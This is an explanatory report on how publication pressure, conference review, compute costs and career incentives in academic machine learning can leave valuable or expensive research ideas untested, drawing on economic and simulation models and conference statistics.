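# Incentives in academic machine-learning research: publication pressure, student projects and untested high-compute ideas

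## How academic machine-learning research is organised

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Both companies and universities do research in it. University researchers work in small groups led by professors. Doctoral students run most of the experiments, grants cover much of the cost, and the groups publish their results as papers. The papers that count most in a career go to three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

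Academic groups mostly choose their own research questions. Their choice depends partly on what looks scientifically promising and partly on practical matters, such as how much a paper would help a student get a job, what the computing costs and who has six months free.

### What it takes to test an idea

In an invented example, a doctoral student suspects that a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text, and the basis of today's chatbots) would perform better if it were trained on easy text before harder text, instead of in shuffled order. The sums below are also invented, but researchers have studied versions of this idea for years. The idea costs nothing and might come from a paper, a group meeting or a passing remark by the student's adviser, the professor who supervises the doctorate.

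Testing the student's idea means building two models that differ only in the order of their training text. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model starts from random numbers and learns from a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage in which researchers train a pretrained model further on a small, specific set of examples. It is far cheaper, and academics can do a lot with it because some companies publish pretrained models for anyone to download. But a downloaded model has already been trained on text in an order its makers chose, so the student has to pretrain both models to answer this question. The student then runs them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed scoring rule, which lets separate research groups compare their results.

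Compute is the computing power all of this uses. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations, or in hours on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does a great many simple calculations at once. One GPU running for one hour is a GPU-hour, so eight GPUs running for three days make 576 of them. A common rule of thumb for the compute of pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. On a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is roughly 83 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour rents for two dollars, the student's pair of models costs a little over $300.

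A sceptic could reply that ordering might help small models but not large ones. Testing this with a model 70 times bigger, trained on 70 times as much text, would take 4,900 times the compute, or about 408,000 GPU-hours. Each of the two models would then cost around $800,000, even though the idea and the code would barely change.

Students rarely pay for their own GPUs. NeurIPS requires accepted papers to disclose outside support, and its sample statement lists typical sources: a government grant, GPUs from a donor and a scholarship from a company. Many universities also run shared machines that research groups queue to use. The professor usually has to win the grant, which takes time away from experiments. Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, a summary of discussions at a 2019 NeurIPS workshop, complain that grant writing and heavy teaching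 turn academic scientists from explorers into managers.

Doctoral students have years set aside for research and few other duties on the same scale, so they write the code, fix failed training runs and draft the paper. Undergraduates also have time for research, but in shorter blocks. Many degrees include a capstone, a substantial project that students complete near the end. A student could well run the $300 version of the experiment as a capstone, but the result might not be enough for a paper. ICLR warns first-time authors that a typical paper there involves significantly more work than a course project.

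### From result to conference

In most sciences, a student would send a result to a journal, whose editor might ask for several rounds of revision. Computer science is the only field where conference papers play a central role and journals carry less weight, according to a German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals* (2026), a paper on how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists. In 1999, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, was already telling promotion committees in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* that "conference publication is preferred in the field".

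Speed is a large part of the attraction of conferences. Sodhani and colleagues report that participants at the 2019 workshop discussed a move to journals and saw the benefit of more rounds of review and more time to polish papers. But they thought the field would probably refuse because researchers expect journals to slow them down. Machine learning has respected journals, which take papers all year. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal papers a place at this December's meeting, compared with 5,290 papers in the main track of the previous year's meeting.

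The conferences have also grown much larger. NeurIPS, which began in 1987, had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and about 26,000 in 2025, by its own count. Each conference has one submission deadline a year. The dates that ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR set for the current round, and those ICML has announced for 2027, follow one another in sequence.

| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Days between the previous conference's decisions and this deadline |
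|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | – |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 6 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 1 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 37 |

Authors may not have the same paper under review at two of these conferences at once, so the gaps in the last column affect when they can resubmit a rejected paper. A paper that is rejected repeatedly can spend most of a year being reviewed and resubmitted. A paper that ICML rejected on 30 April could go to NeurIPS within the week. If NeurIPS rejected it too, its authors had one day before the ICLR deadline, and ICLR abstracts had been due a week before that deadline, when the NeurIPS decision was still unknown.

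Many papers need more than one submission to be accepted. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of papers on large pretrained models at eight conferences, puts the usual acceptance rate at 25% to 35%. While cleaning its collection of some 6,500 papers, the research team found 123 rejected or withdrawn papers that had appeared again at another of the eight conferences. The team matched papers by title, so it will have missed any that were renamed.

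Conference deadlines are also much stricter than any at a journal. ICML grants no extensions under any circumstances. NeurIPS lets authors report new results when they answer reviewers, but they can't revise the paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. If the student's second model finishes training in the middle of May, it is too late to submit the comparison to NeurIPS, and the next main deadline is in late September.

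All three conferences allow authors to post a preprint, a public version that has not been through review, and many researchers do so as soon as they have a full draft. Other groups can then read the paper and build on it months before the conference decides whether to accept it, so acceptance works largely as a credential.

### Reviewers and area chairs

Volunteers review conference submissions, and most of them are authors too. ICML requires every submission to name an author who will review other people's papers, unless none of the authors qualifies or those who do already have conference duties. To qualify, ICML asks for research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. A doctoral student waiting for a decision on their own paper may well be reviewing five or six others in the same weeks.

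Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Each reviewer checks whether the experiments or proofs support the claims and writes an assessment. At ICML, reviewers mark soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Soundness and significance are marked separately because a paper can be entirely correct but only modestly significant. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their scores before discussing the paper among themselves.

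An area chair runs this process for a batch of papers. ACM FAccT (2025), a related conference on fairness and accountability in computing, compares the job to that of an acting editor at a journal. At ICML, the area chair checks that each paper has suitable reviewers, finds emergency replacements when reviews don't arrive, and makes sure each paper gets at least three good reviews. The area chair then leads the discussion and writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML wants area chairs who are at least as senior as a junior professor. A senior area chair oversees them, and the programme chairs make the final decisions.

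Area chairs have considerable influence over which papers a conference accepts. The organisers of NeurIPS tell them in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgment "largely determines our program". The 2025 meeting had 21,575 submissions to its main track. Its chairs report in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that area chairs often succeeded when they argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and that some papers with high scores were rejected because an area chair had spotted a serious flaw. Area chairs do this work in their evenings and weekends. One area chair, leimao (2026), describes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* finding it hard to handle 16 papers, well above the load at any earlier conference.

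### The career ladder

Machine-learning researchers usually complete an undergraduate degree, sometimes a master's, and then a doctorate lasting roughly three to six years. After the doctorate they take a company or academic post, often following a few years as a postdoctoral researcher. Those who get a faculty job typically work towards tenure, a permanent position that the university grants or refuses after some years. Companies hire researchers from the same pool and pay much better.

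Publications matter at every stage of an academic machine-learning career. Professors choosing doctoral students look at grades and recommendation letters, and according to Sodhani and colleagues they often expect applicants to have published already. During the doctorate, accepted papers affect when a student can graduate. Universities and companies then look for first-author papers at the main conferences, because the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. The number of accepted papers also affects whether a professor gets tenure. This account comes from people in the field comparing impressions at a workshop. They did not measure how much weight committees give to each paper, and the written rules for these decisions cover somewhat more than publications.

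The computer science department at Swarthmore, a small American college, wants tenure candidates to have built an active research programme that goes beyond the dissertation. Its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* describe conferences as the typical premier venue, but allow that practices differ between subfields. To explain how conference papers work in computing, the department gives the college's tenure committee CRA's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), which also recommends giving credit for software, datasets and benchmarks. It is hard to know how far committees follow such advice when they have many applications and little time to read them.

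### Why an idea may go untested

In the example of the student with the two reading orders, there are three quite different reasons why nobody might ever run the experiment.

A student may get no credit for testing whether the order of the text matters. The most likely result is perhaps that it makes no difference. That negative result would be useful to anyone about to try the same thing, but the student needs first-author papers and may doubt that reviewers will want this one. Even if GPUs were available, the student would reasonably pick another project.

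An idea may also go untested because the group has no money for compute. For example, a student may be keen to test it, the adviser may agree, and reviewers may be eager for a clear answer at large scale, but the group cannot find $1.6 million for two training runs.

An idea can also go untested because no researcher has the time. A small-scale test might cost little and make a decent paper, but the adviser may have a dozen such ideas and only three students, all of them busy until the next deadline.

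These cases look identical from outside because each leaves the same gap in the literature, as does an idea that experts have considered and think is bad, or one that a company tested and never wrote up. They also overlap, since an experiment that promises little credit will struggle to attract a grant or a student. This report examines them separately because the remedies differ. Free GPU-hours would make the large experiment possible, with its bill of $1.6 million, but wouldn't help the one in the notebook, which needs a person to run it. A capstone student with a few hundred dollars could do that.

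## Why a researcher may avoid a valuable question

A question can be very important to a field and still be a poor choice for the researcher who would have to answer it. The researcher loses years if the project fails, while most of the benefit of a success goes to other people. Economists, philosophers and social scientists have modeled this conflict, but simple arithmetic is enough to show how it arises.

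### A student with 24 months

Take an invented doctoral student who has 24 months of research time left and needs three accepted papers to get the job they want. They could spend the time on six small projects. Each project gets two tries at a conference, and each try has a 25% chance of acceptance, at the low end of real rates. The chance that a small project ends as a paper is

1 − 0.75² = 0.4375

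so six of them produce about 2.6 papers on average. If the outcomes are independent, the student has a 53% chance of three or more.

The student could instead spend all 24 months on one ambitious project with a 20% chance of success. If a success would be worth as much to science as 20 small papers, the project is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 units on average, against 2.6 for the six small ones. It is therefore the better choice for the field. The student would still prefer the small projects, because the ambitious one would produce at most one paper and miss the target even if it succeeded.

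The field can also spread its risk across many projects, which a student can't do. If ten students each took a different ambitious project, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. On average, two students would succeed and eight would finish with no paper.

Changing how a hiring committee counts papers would still leave small projects as the safer choice for the student. If the committee treated the big success as equal to three small papers, the ambitious project would give the student a 20% chance of the job instead of zero, still far below the 53% chance with small projects. If the committee required only one paper, the student would have a 97% chance of meeting that requirement with small projects. Suppose instead that the ambitious project took only 12 months, leaving time for three small ones. The expected scientific value would be 5.3 units, more than under either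 of the other plans, but the student's chance of three papers would drop to 15%.

The disagreement between the student and the field depends on the assumption that the success is worth 20 small papers, which nobody could know in advance. If it were worth fewer than about 13, the field would prefer the small projects too. The student doesn't consider this value, so they would make the same choice whether it was 13 or 1,000.

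### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Committees count papers partly because the value of a question is hard to observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job much better than another. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

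In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only noisy signals of the results, and pays a wage that depends on them. With two tasks the wage is

w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b

where x₁ and x₂ are the signals, a₁ and a₂ are the rates of pay for each, and b is a fixed amount. The worker weighs the expected wage against the cost of the effort, and also subtracts something for risk if the wage is uncertain. For a researcher, x₁ could be the number of accepted papers and x₂ the long-run value of the questions. If nobody can observe the second in time to pay for it, a₂ is zero. An hour spent finding a better question then tires the researcher as much as an hour spent on a paper, and earns nothing. A higher a₁ makes this worse, because it draws still more attention to papers.

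Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that paying a fixed wage can be an employer's best choice, even when one task can be measured well. More generally, the harder an activity is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other activity that competes for the same attention.

The theory fits the student's problem well, but in academia no single employer sets the student's incentives. A doctoral stipend is close to a fixed wage. The strong incentive is the job after the degree, and the committee that hires for it is usually at another institution.

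### Selection without strategy

Small projects can become the norm even if researchers don't choose them strategically. Suppose half of all students took ambitious projects out of curiosity, without thinking about their careers, and none of them published the three papers needed to become a professor. Every new professor would then come from the other half and would teach the next students to work the same way.

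Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulate this kind of process with 100 laboratories whose members never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods. Rigour takes time, so the chance that a laboratory begins a new study in any round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Rigour also reduces false positives, which are results that seem to support a wrong hypothesis. In the main runs, every laboratory recognises a true hypothesis 80% of the time and mistakenly supports a false one at a rate of 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e). One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals accept positive results, but they accept negative results only from studies that repeat earlier work.

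The laboratories start with an effort of 75. By these formulas, a laboratory at this level publishes a new finding in about 8% of rounds, and 36% of its findings are wrong. A laboratory with the minimum effort publishes in 68% of rounds, and 88% of its findings are wrong. At the end of each round, one of the older laboratories closes, and a new one replaces it and copies, with occasional small changes, the methods of a laboratory that has collected many rewards. Over a million rounds, average effort fell to near its minimum.

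Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication (repeating published studies) would stop the decline. They made half of all studies replications, and a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a publication whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Effort fell more slowly but still dropped to the minimum. In a simpler version of the simulation, careful laboratories could do better on average than careless ones when replication was common. But the few most successful laboratories were careless ones whose errors nobody had caught, and in the full model new laboratories copy the most successful ones.

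Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is about research methods. Every new finding in it earns the same reward, so a laboratory can't choose a more valuable question. They extend the argument to the choice of question without simulating it. If shallower work produces more papers, they argue, researchers drawn to problems that take years may find themselves without jobs. This is plausible, since it requires only that students learn habits from their advisers and that committees hire by number of papers. They admit that they did not test how sensitive the model is to all its settings, but they expect the result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort means more output.

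They also looked for signs of the process in real research. In 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a real but small effect. The figure did not improve over the period, although methodologists had complained about it since 1962. Selection for quick papers would produce this result, but so could ordinary misunderstanding of statistics.

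### What risky research earns

If these theories are right, researchers should expect little reward for pursuing risky questions. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tested this in biomedical chemistry, using about 6.5 million abstracts published between 1934 and 2008. They built a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. A paper could repeat existing links, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical. They call introducing a new chemical a jump.

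From 1983 to 2008, about 86% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12% were new links and 2% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Most of the untried links were probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues doubt that this explains why researchers explored so few of them.

The riskier papers received more citations on average. Foster and colleagues used these averages to calculate how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worth attempting.

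| Type of project | Mean citations per published paper | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | – |
| New link | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| New chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The last column assumes a researcher who cares only about citations and doesn't mind risk. A successful project with a new chemical receives about 1.5 times as many citations as a successful repeat, so the two have equal expected citations if the new-chemical project succeeds about two-thirds as often. Foster and colleagues think the real success rate is lower than that, which would make repetition the better choice, but they could not check because failed projects leave no abstracts. If projects with new links succeed 80% as often as repeats, they become the better choice. The calculation also leaves out how long each kind of project takes.

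Some researchers take risks anyway. Foster and colleagues found more new links and new chemicals in the work of winners of any of 137 scientific prizes, and suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition explains risk-taking that citations alone would not. The prize data can't show whether such risks are worthwhile, because researchers who took the same risks and failed are not among the winners.

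If citations measured scientific value, a risky success would be worth about 1.5 ordinary papers, far less than the 13 needed for the field to prefer the ambitious project in the invented student's case. The field therefore loses much when researchers play safe only if a few successes are worth far more than the average suggests, or if citations are a poor measure of value. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the study found that citations vary more for rare strategies. But it did not measure scientific value or examine machine learning.

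### How competition can spread researchers out

Ambition can also push researchers towards neglected questions. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists choosing between two methods for finding a molecule's structure. Everyone agrees that the first is more likely to work. If each chemist simply picks the better method, nobody tries the second, and they won't find the structure if only the second method can reveal it.

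Kitcher gives the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it as

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k is how quickly extra workers help. As an invented case, let there be 100 chemists, with k = 0.1 and p equal to 0.5 for the first method and 0.4 for the second. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work. If all 100 chemists use the first method, the community has a 50% chance of finding the structure. The best division is about 51 to 49, which raises the chance to 89%.

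Now suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 100 on the first method, each has a 0.5% chance. A chemist who switches alone to the second has a 3.8% chance, and so has reason to switch. Others follow until switching no longer improves their chances, at a split of about 56 to 44. The community's chance of success is then 89% again, less than one percentage point below the best possible. The community does much better with these selfish chemists than with chemists who each want only to use the best method.

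The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains why science gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, a custom called the priority rule. His explanation is that a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society. Researchers who know the rule will weigh a project's promise against the number of rivals already working on it, and some will choose a less promising project with fewer rivals.

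Competition for credit doesn't always spread researchers across different projects. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens considers several reasons why far too many of them might crowd into one programme. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that credit doesn't automatically go to the right person. In their simulation, two scientists make the same discovery, and each colleague credits whichever of them they hear about first. Well-connected scientists tend to get more of the credit. When one group had entered the field earlier than another, its members won 42.3% of contests against the newer group and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied. Newcomers who expect this have less reason to risk a project of their own.

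Kitcher found another failure that matters more for expensive questions. Some methods need a critical mass of people before they have much chance of working. With the same 100 chemists and the same values of p, suppose the second method reaches its full potential only with 40 people, and the first few contribute very little. A chemist who moves alone has a 0.07% chance of the prize, against 0.5% for staying, so nobody goes first. If a laboratory head moves ten people together, each has a 0.6% chance, which is better than staying. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" makes a scientific community more flexible. Similarly, a machine-learning professor with several students might start work that no student would begin alone, although much of the risk would still fall on the students' careers.

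Competition for priority therefore works best among questions that a single researcher has the resources to attempt. It does not shorten a two-year project for a student who needs three papers. It also relies on each person's reward shrinking as more people work on the same question, and that effect weakens if a conference accepts several papers on the same popular method.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

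Kitcher's prize has a fixed value, but the reward for a conference paper depends on reviewers, who have limited time and incentives of their own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, model how researchers and reviewers influence each other. They worry that AI systems now let people produce a convincing paper, or review one badly, with little effort.

Authors in the model choose between two kinds of research. They choose and shape acceptance-oriented research mainly for its chance of passing review. They choose exploratory research for what it might discover, and accept that it may be harder to publish. Reviewers can assess a paper carefully, by checking its important claims, or by proxy, by relying on easily checked signs of quality such as a familiar structure or an automated score.

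In Liu and colleagues' model, an author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the value of acceptance, minus the cost of the work. They set the value at 1 and the cost at 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work and 0.2 for exploratory work. They also assume that each kind of reviewing favours a different kind of research.

| Author's choice | Chance of acceptance, careful review | Payoff | Chance of acceptance, proxy review | Payoff |
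|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |

If y is the share of reviews that rely on proxies, acceptance-oriented work has an advantage over exploration of −0.1 + 0.4y, which becomes positive once y passes 25%. Researchers start to abandon exploration while nearly three-quarters of reviews are still careful, because exploration requires more resources to begin with.

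Liu and colleagues model reviewers as weighing the time that proxy assessment saves against the satisfaction or benefit of judging a paper correctly. They assume that acceptance-oriented authors add to reviewers' workload, for instance by submitting more papers, and a heavier workload increases the time saved. If x is the share of such authors, proxy assessment has an advantage of −0.2 + 0.4x, so reviewers prefer it once x passes 50%.

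The option that pays better gradually spreads through each group:

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(−0.1 + 0.4y)
- dy/dt = ρy(1 − y)(−0.2 + 0.4x)

Here ρ is how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors. If the shares of acceptance-oriented authors and proxy reviewers both start below their thresholds, both shrink, and the community ends up with exploratory authors and careful reviewers. If both start above, the community ends up with acceptance-oriented authors and proxy reviewers. Both outcomes are stable, so the community returns to them after a small disturbance.

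When only one share is above its threshold, authors and reviewers at first move in opposite directions, and the result depends on where they started. Liu and colleagues derive an exact boundary between the starting points that lead to each outcome. If both groups adjust at the same speed, a community where 20% of authors are acceptance-oriented recovers as long as fewer than about 58% of reviews rely on proxies. If 80% of authors are acceptance-oriented, the limit is only about 5%. The result also depends on how fast each group adjusts. Of 1,681 starting points, 462 led to careful reviewing when reviewers adjusted at a quarter of the authors' speed, and 642 did when reviewers adjusted four times as fast as authors.

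In the worse state of Liu and colleagues' model, an author who switches to exploration when others don't loses acceptances, and a reviewer who switches to careful checking when others don't loses time. *Academic Mechanism Design*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, describes a related problem in grant writing. If all researchers wrote half as many proposals, funders would divide the money in roughly the same way, but a researcher who cuts back alone loses out. Even after everyone had agreed to cut back, researchers would be tempted to write more again. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a community that crossed the boundary into the better state would stay there, so temporary support for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect.

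The acceptance rate is 65% in both stable states, so a conference could not tell them apart by counting accepted papers. Liu and colleagues give an accepted exploratory paper a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, so the average value per submission is 0.65 in the good state and 0.39 in the bad one. This 40% loss follows from the choice of 0.6. If acceptance-oriented papers had a value of 1.2 instead, behavior in the model would not change, but the bad state would have the higher average value, at 0.78.

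Other changes to the assumptions affect the behaviour itself. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, the good state is no longer stable, even when all reviewers are careful. If the conference has a fixed number of places, some acceptance-oriented work also survives alongside careful review. If authors' choices do not affect reviewers, both starting points that Liu and colleagues tested lead back to careful review.

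Liu and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast what will happen at a particular conference. Applying the model to a real conference would require measuring how much exploratory papers lose when reviewers take shortcuts, and how much acceptance-oriented submissions lead reviewers to take them. If either effect is absent, the model no longer has two competing stable states.

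## What conference review rewards

Liu and colleagues had to assume how reviewers respond to each kind of research. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the ICLR programme chairs say that reviewers judge whether a paper's main claims have convincing evidence and whether its finding is "new, unexpected, and important". The chairs consider the first judgement mostly objective, though checking the evidence can take a huge amount of work, and call significance "entirely subjective". A student who picks a project in January therefore has to guess what three or four reviewers will find important in the autumn.

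### More papers, similar odds

Reviewers have far more to read than they used to. Main-track submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and submissions to ICML doubled in a single year.

| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
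| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

These are the conferences' own counts, from NeurIPS, ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026). The ICML 2025 figures come from an official email that a participant copied into a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

The submission counts for the two latest rounds are less certain. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, puts NeurIPS 2026 at around 40,000. Hiemstra (2026) put ICLR 2027 at 60,000 in a social media post in October. The post includes a screenshot of a table that seems to put ICLR 2026 at 55,972, nearly three times the official count. That number is probably the total for 2013 to 2026, because the caption says that ICLR 2027 received more papers than all earlier meetings combined. ICLR had not posted a count on its blog by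 late November, so the 60,000 figure is unconfirmed.

More submissions have not made acceptance much less likely, because the conferences have accepted more papers too. The NeurIPS chairs say that space played a negligible role in 2025 and that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. The official rates also understate the odds for authors who do not withdraw. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after poor reviews. The chairs accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

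The supply of reviewers is a bigger problem. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions rose by 68% and its reviewers by 18%. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, likewise say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. NeurIPS filled the gap in 2025 partly with people who nominated themselves, which meant more first-time area chairs. Its chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

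### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much the decision on a paper depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two independent committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. The two committees each reached a decision on 166 papers.

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
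|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee A rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Half of the papers that committee A accepted would have been rejected if committee B had decided alone. The committees' decisions were still a good deal more consistent than a lottery, in which two committees accepting the same number of papers would have disagreed on about 64.

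In 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, that year's chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Growth up to 2021 had apparently not made decisions less consistent, but submissions have roughly quadrupled since then if Raffel's figure is right.

A crude model of the 2014 table assumes that 48% of the papers had no chance of acceptance and that each of the others had a 51% chance with either committee. Real papers' chances surely vary more smoothly, but this model reproduces all four numbers in the table almost exactly. Under this model, a student with a clearly competent paper had about an even chance of acceptance, and another month of polishing would have changed little.

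### Why noisy decisions favour volume

Suppose a student can finish either two quick papers or one careful paper in the same time. If reviewers judge quality precisely, a quick paper might have a 10% chance of acceptance and a careful one 80%, so the careful paper is the better choice, with 0.8 acceptances on average against 0.2. If reviews are noisier, the chances might be 30% and 45%, and the two quick papers become the better choice, with 0.6 acceptances on average against 0.45. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less acceptance depends on quality, the less a student gains by spending time on it.

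Noise also makes it worth resubmitting a rejected paper unchanged. A weak paper with a 10% chance at each conference has a 27% chance of getting in somewhere after three tries, while a strong paper with a 60% chance at each has a 94% chance. The strong paper is six times as likely to be accepted on the first try, but only about three and a half times as likely after three. A rejected author also can't easily tell whether the reviewers found a real weakness or the paper was unlucky.

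An author who submits a doubtful paper uses several hours of other researchers' time, since the average ICLR 2026 submission received about four reviews. But ICLR publishes rejected papers with their authors' names once review is over, which ought to discourage anyone who cares about their reputation from submitting doubtful work.

Submitting many papers can lead to more publications even if a smaller share is accepted. ICLR's chairs report that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and that many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the average. But an author who submits 30 papers and has 15% accepted still gets four or five into a main conference, which is more than many students publish in a whole doctorate. ICLR has since capped the number of submissions per author.

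### The same score in different research areas

An author's odds of acceptance also vary with the paper's topic. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 into topics. They then compared acceptance rates across topics for papers with the same average reviewer score.

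Over the six years, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Some of this range could reflect better papers on some topics, but acceptance rates also differed by topic among papers with similar scores. Among those averaging about 5 out of 10, the five most successful topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6%, compared with 6.6% for the five least successful.

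This eightfold difference is an extreme, as Xu and colleagues say. It compares the top and bottom of 55 topics, with around 80 papers in each, and pools years in which standards changed. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Luck could account for much of that gap. If two topics each had 60 papers and every paper had the same 35% chance, the median gap would also be about 6 points.

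Xu and colleagues used a better test and found that knowing a paper's topic helps to predict the decision even when its score and year are known. In the versions of the test that allow for papers belonging to several topics, chance would produce a result this strong only two or three times in a hundred. So the effect is probably real, but likely small for most pairs of topics.

The researchers could not establish why the bar for acceptance was higher in some topics than in others. If reviewers in some topics were stricter because they were more expert, their confidence should have been higher where the bar was higher, and it wasn't. Acceptance also didn't fall most in the fastest-growing areas, which would be expected if growth mainly brought in weak papers. Area chairs may be making sensible adjustments for communities that score harshly, and they may also know things about a paper that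 the score leaves out.

Whatever the reason, a student choosing a topic might look at figures like these.

| Topic | What researchers study | Submissions, 2025 and 2026 | Acceptance rate, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling | Giving a model more computing while it answers | 34, then 323 | 55.9%, then 37.5% |
| Flow matching | A way to train programs that generate images and other data | 85, then 257 | 40.0%, then 37.0% |
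| Language-model agents | Models that carry out tasks with tools | 107, then 318 | 29.9%, then 26.1% |
| Gradient descent | The basic procedure for training models | 261, then 275 | 36.4%, then 34.9% |
| Graph neural networks | Models for networks of connected items | 416, then 444 | 28.6%, then 19.8% |
| Active learning | Choosing which examples people should label | 56, then 60 | 17.9%, then 15.0% |

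New topics often have higher acceptance rates, but not always. In 2026, gradient descent, one of the oldest subjects in the field, had a higher rate than agents, one of the most fashionable. Choosing a topic by last year's rate is also risky. A student who moved to test-time scaling because of its 56% acceptance rate would have faced nearly ten times as many competing papers a year later, and a much lower rate. These are raw rates, so they don't show whether a given paper would do better under a different heading. Strong groups may reach new topics first, which would raise the rates for those topics.

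### Benchmark gains, equations and scale

Researchers have complained for years that reviewers mistake the appearance of depth for real depth. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote that review emphasizes technical novelty, and that authors respond with complicated models and unnecessary mathematics. Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to put more equations in a paper. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not recommending this as good science.

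The paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training method, included a theorem for a simpler class of problems than the ones the method was meant for, and other researchers later found its proof to be wrong. In another case, a series of papers credited their improvements to new model designs, but researchers who re-examined them found that the gains had come from better tuning, meaning more careful choice of settings such as the size of each training step. With equal tuning, a design from 1997 performed best.

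Lipton and Steinhardt also described an attitude in the field that strong results excuse weak arguments. They wrote the paper to start a debate, included their own work among the bad examples and said they were not offering a balanced view. They did not count how often reviewers reward these habits.

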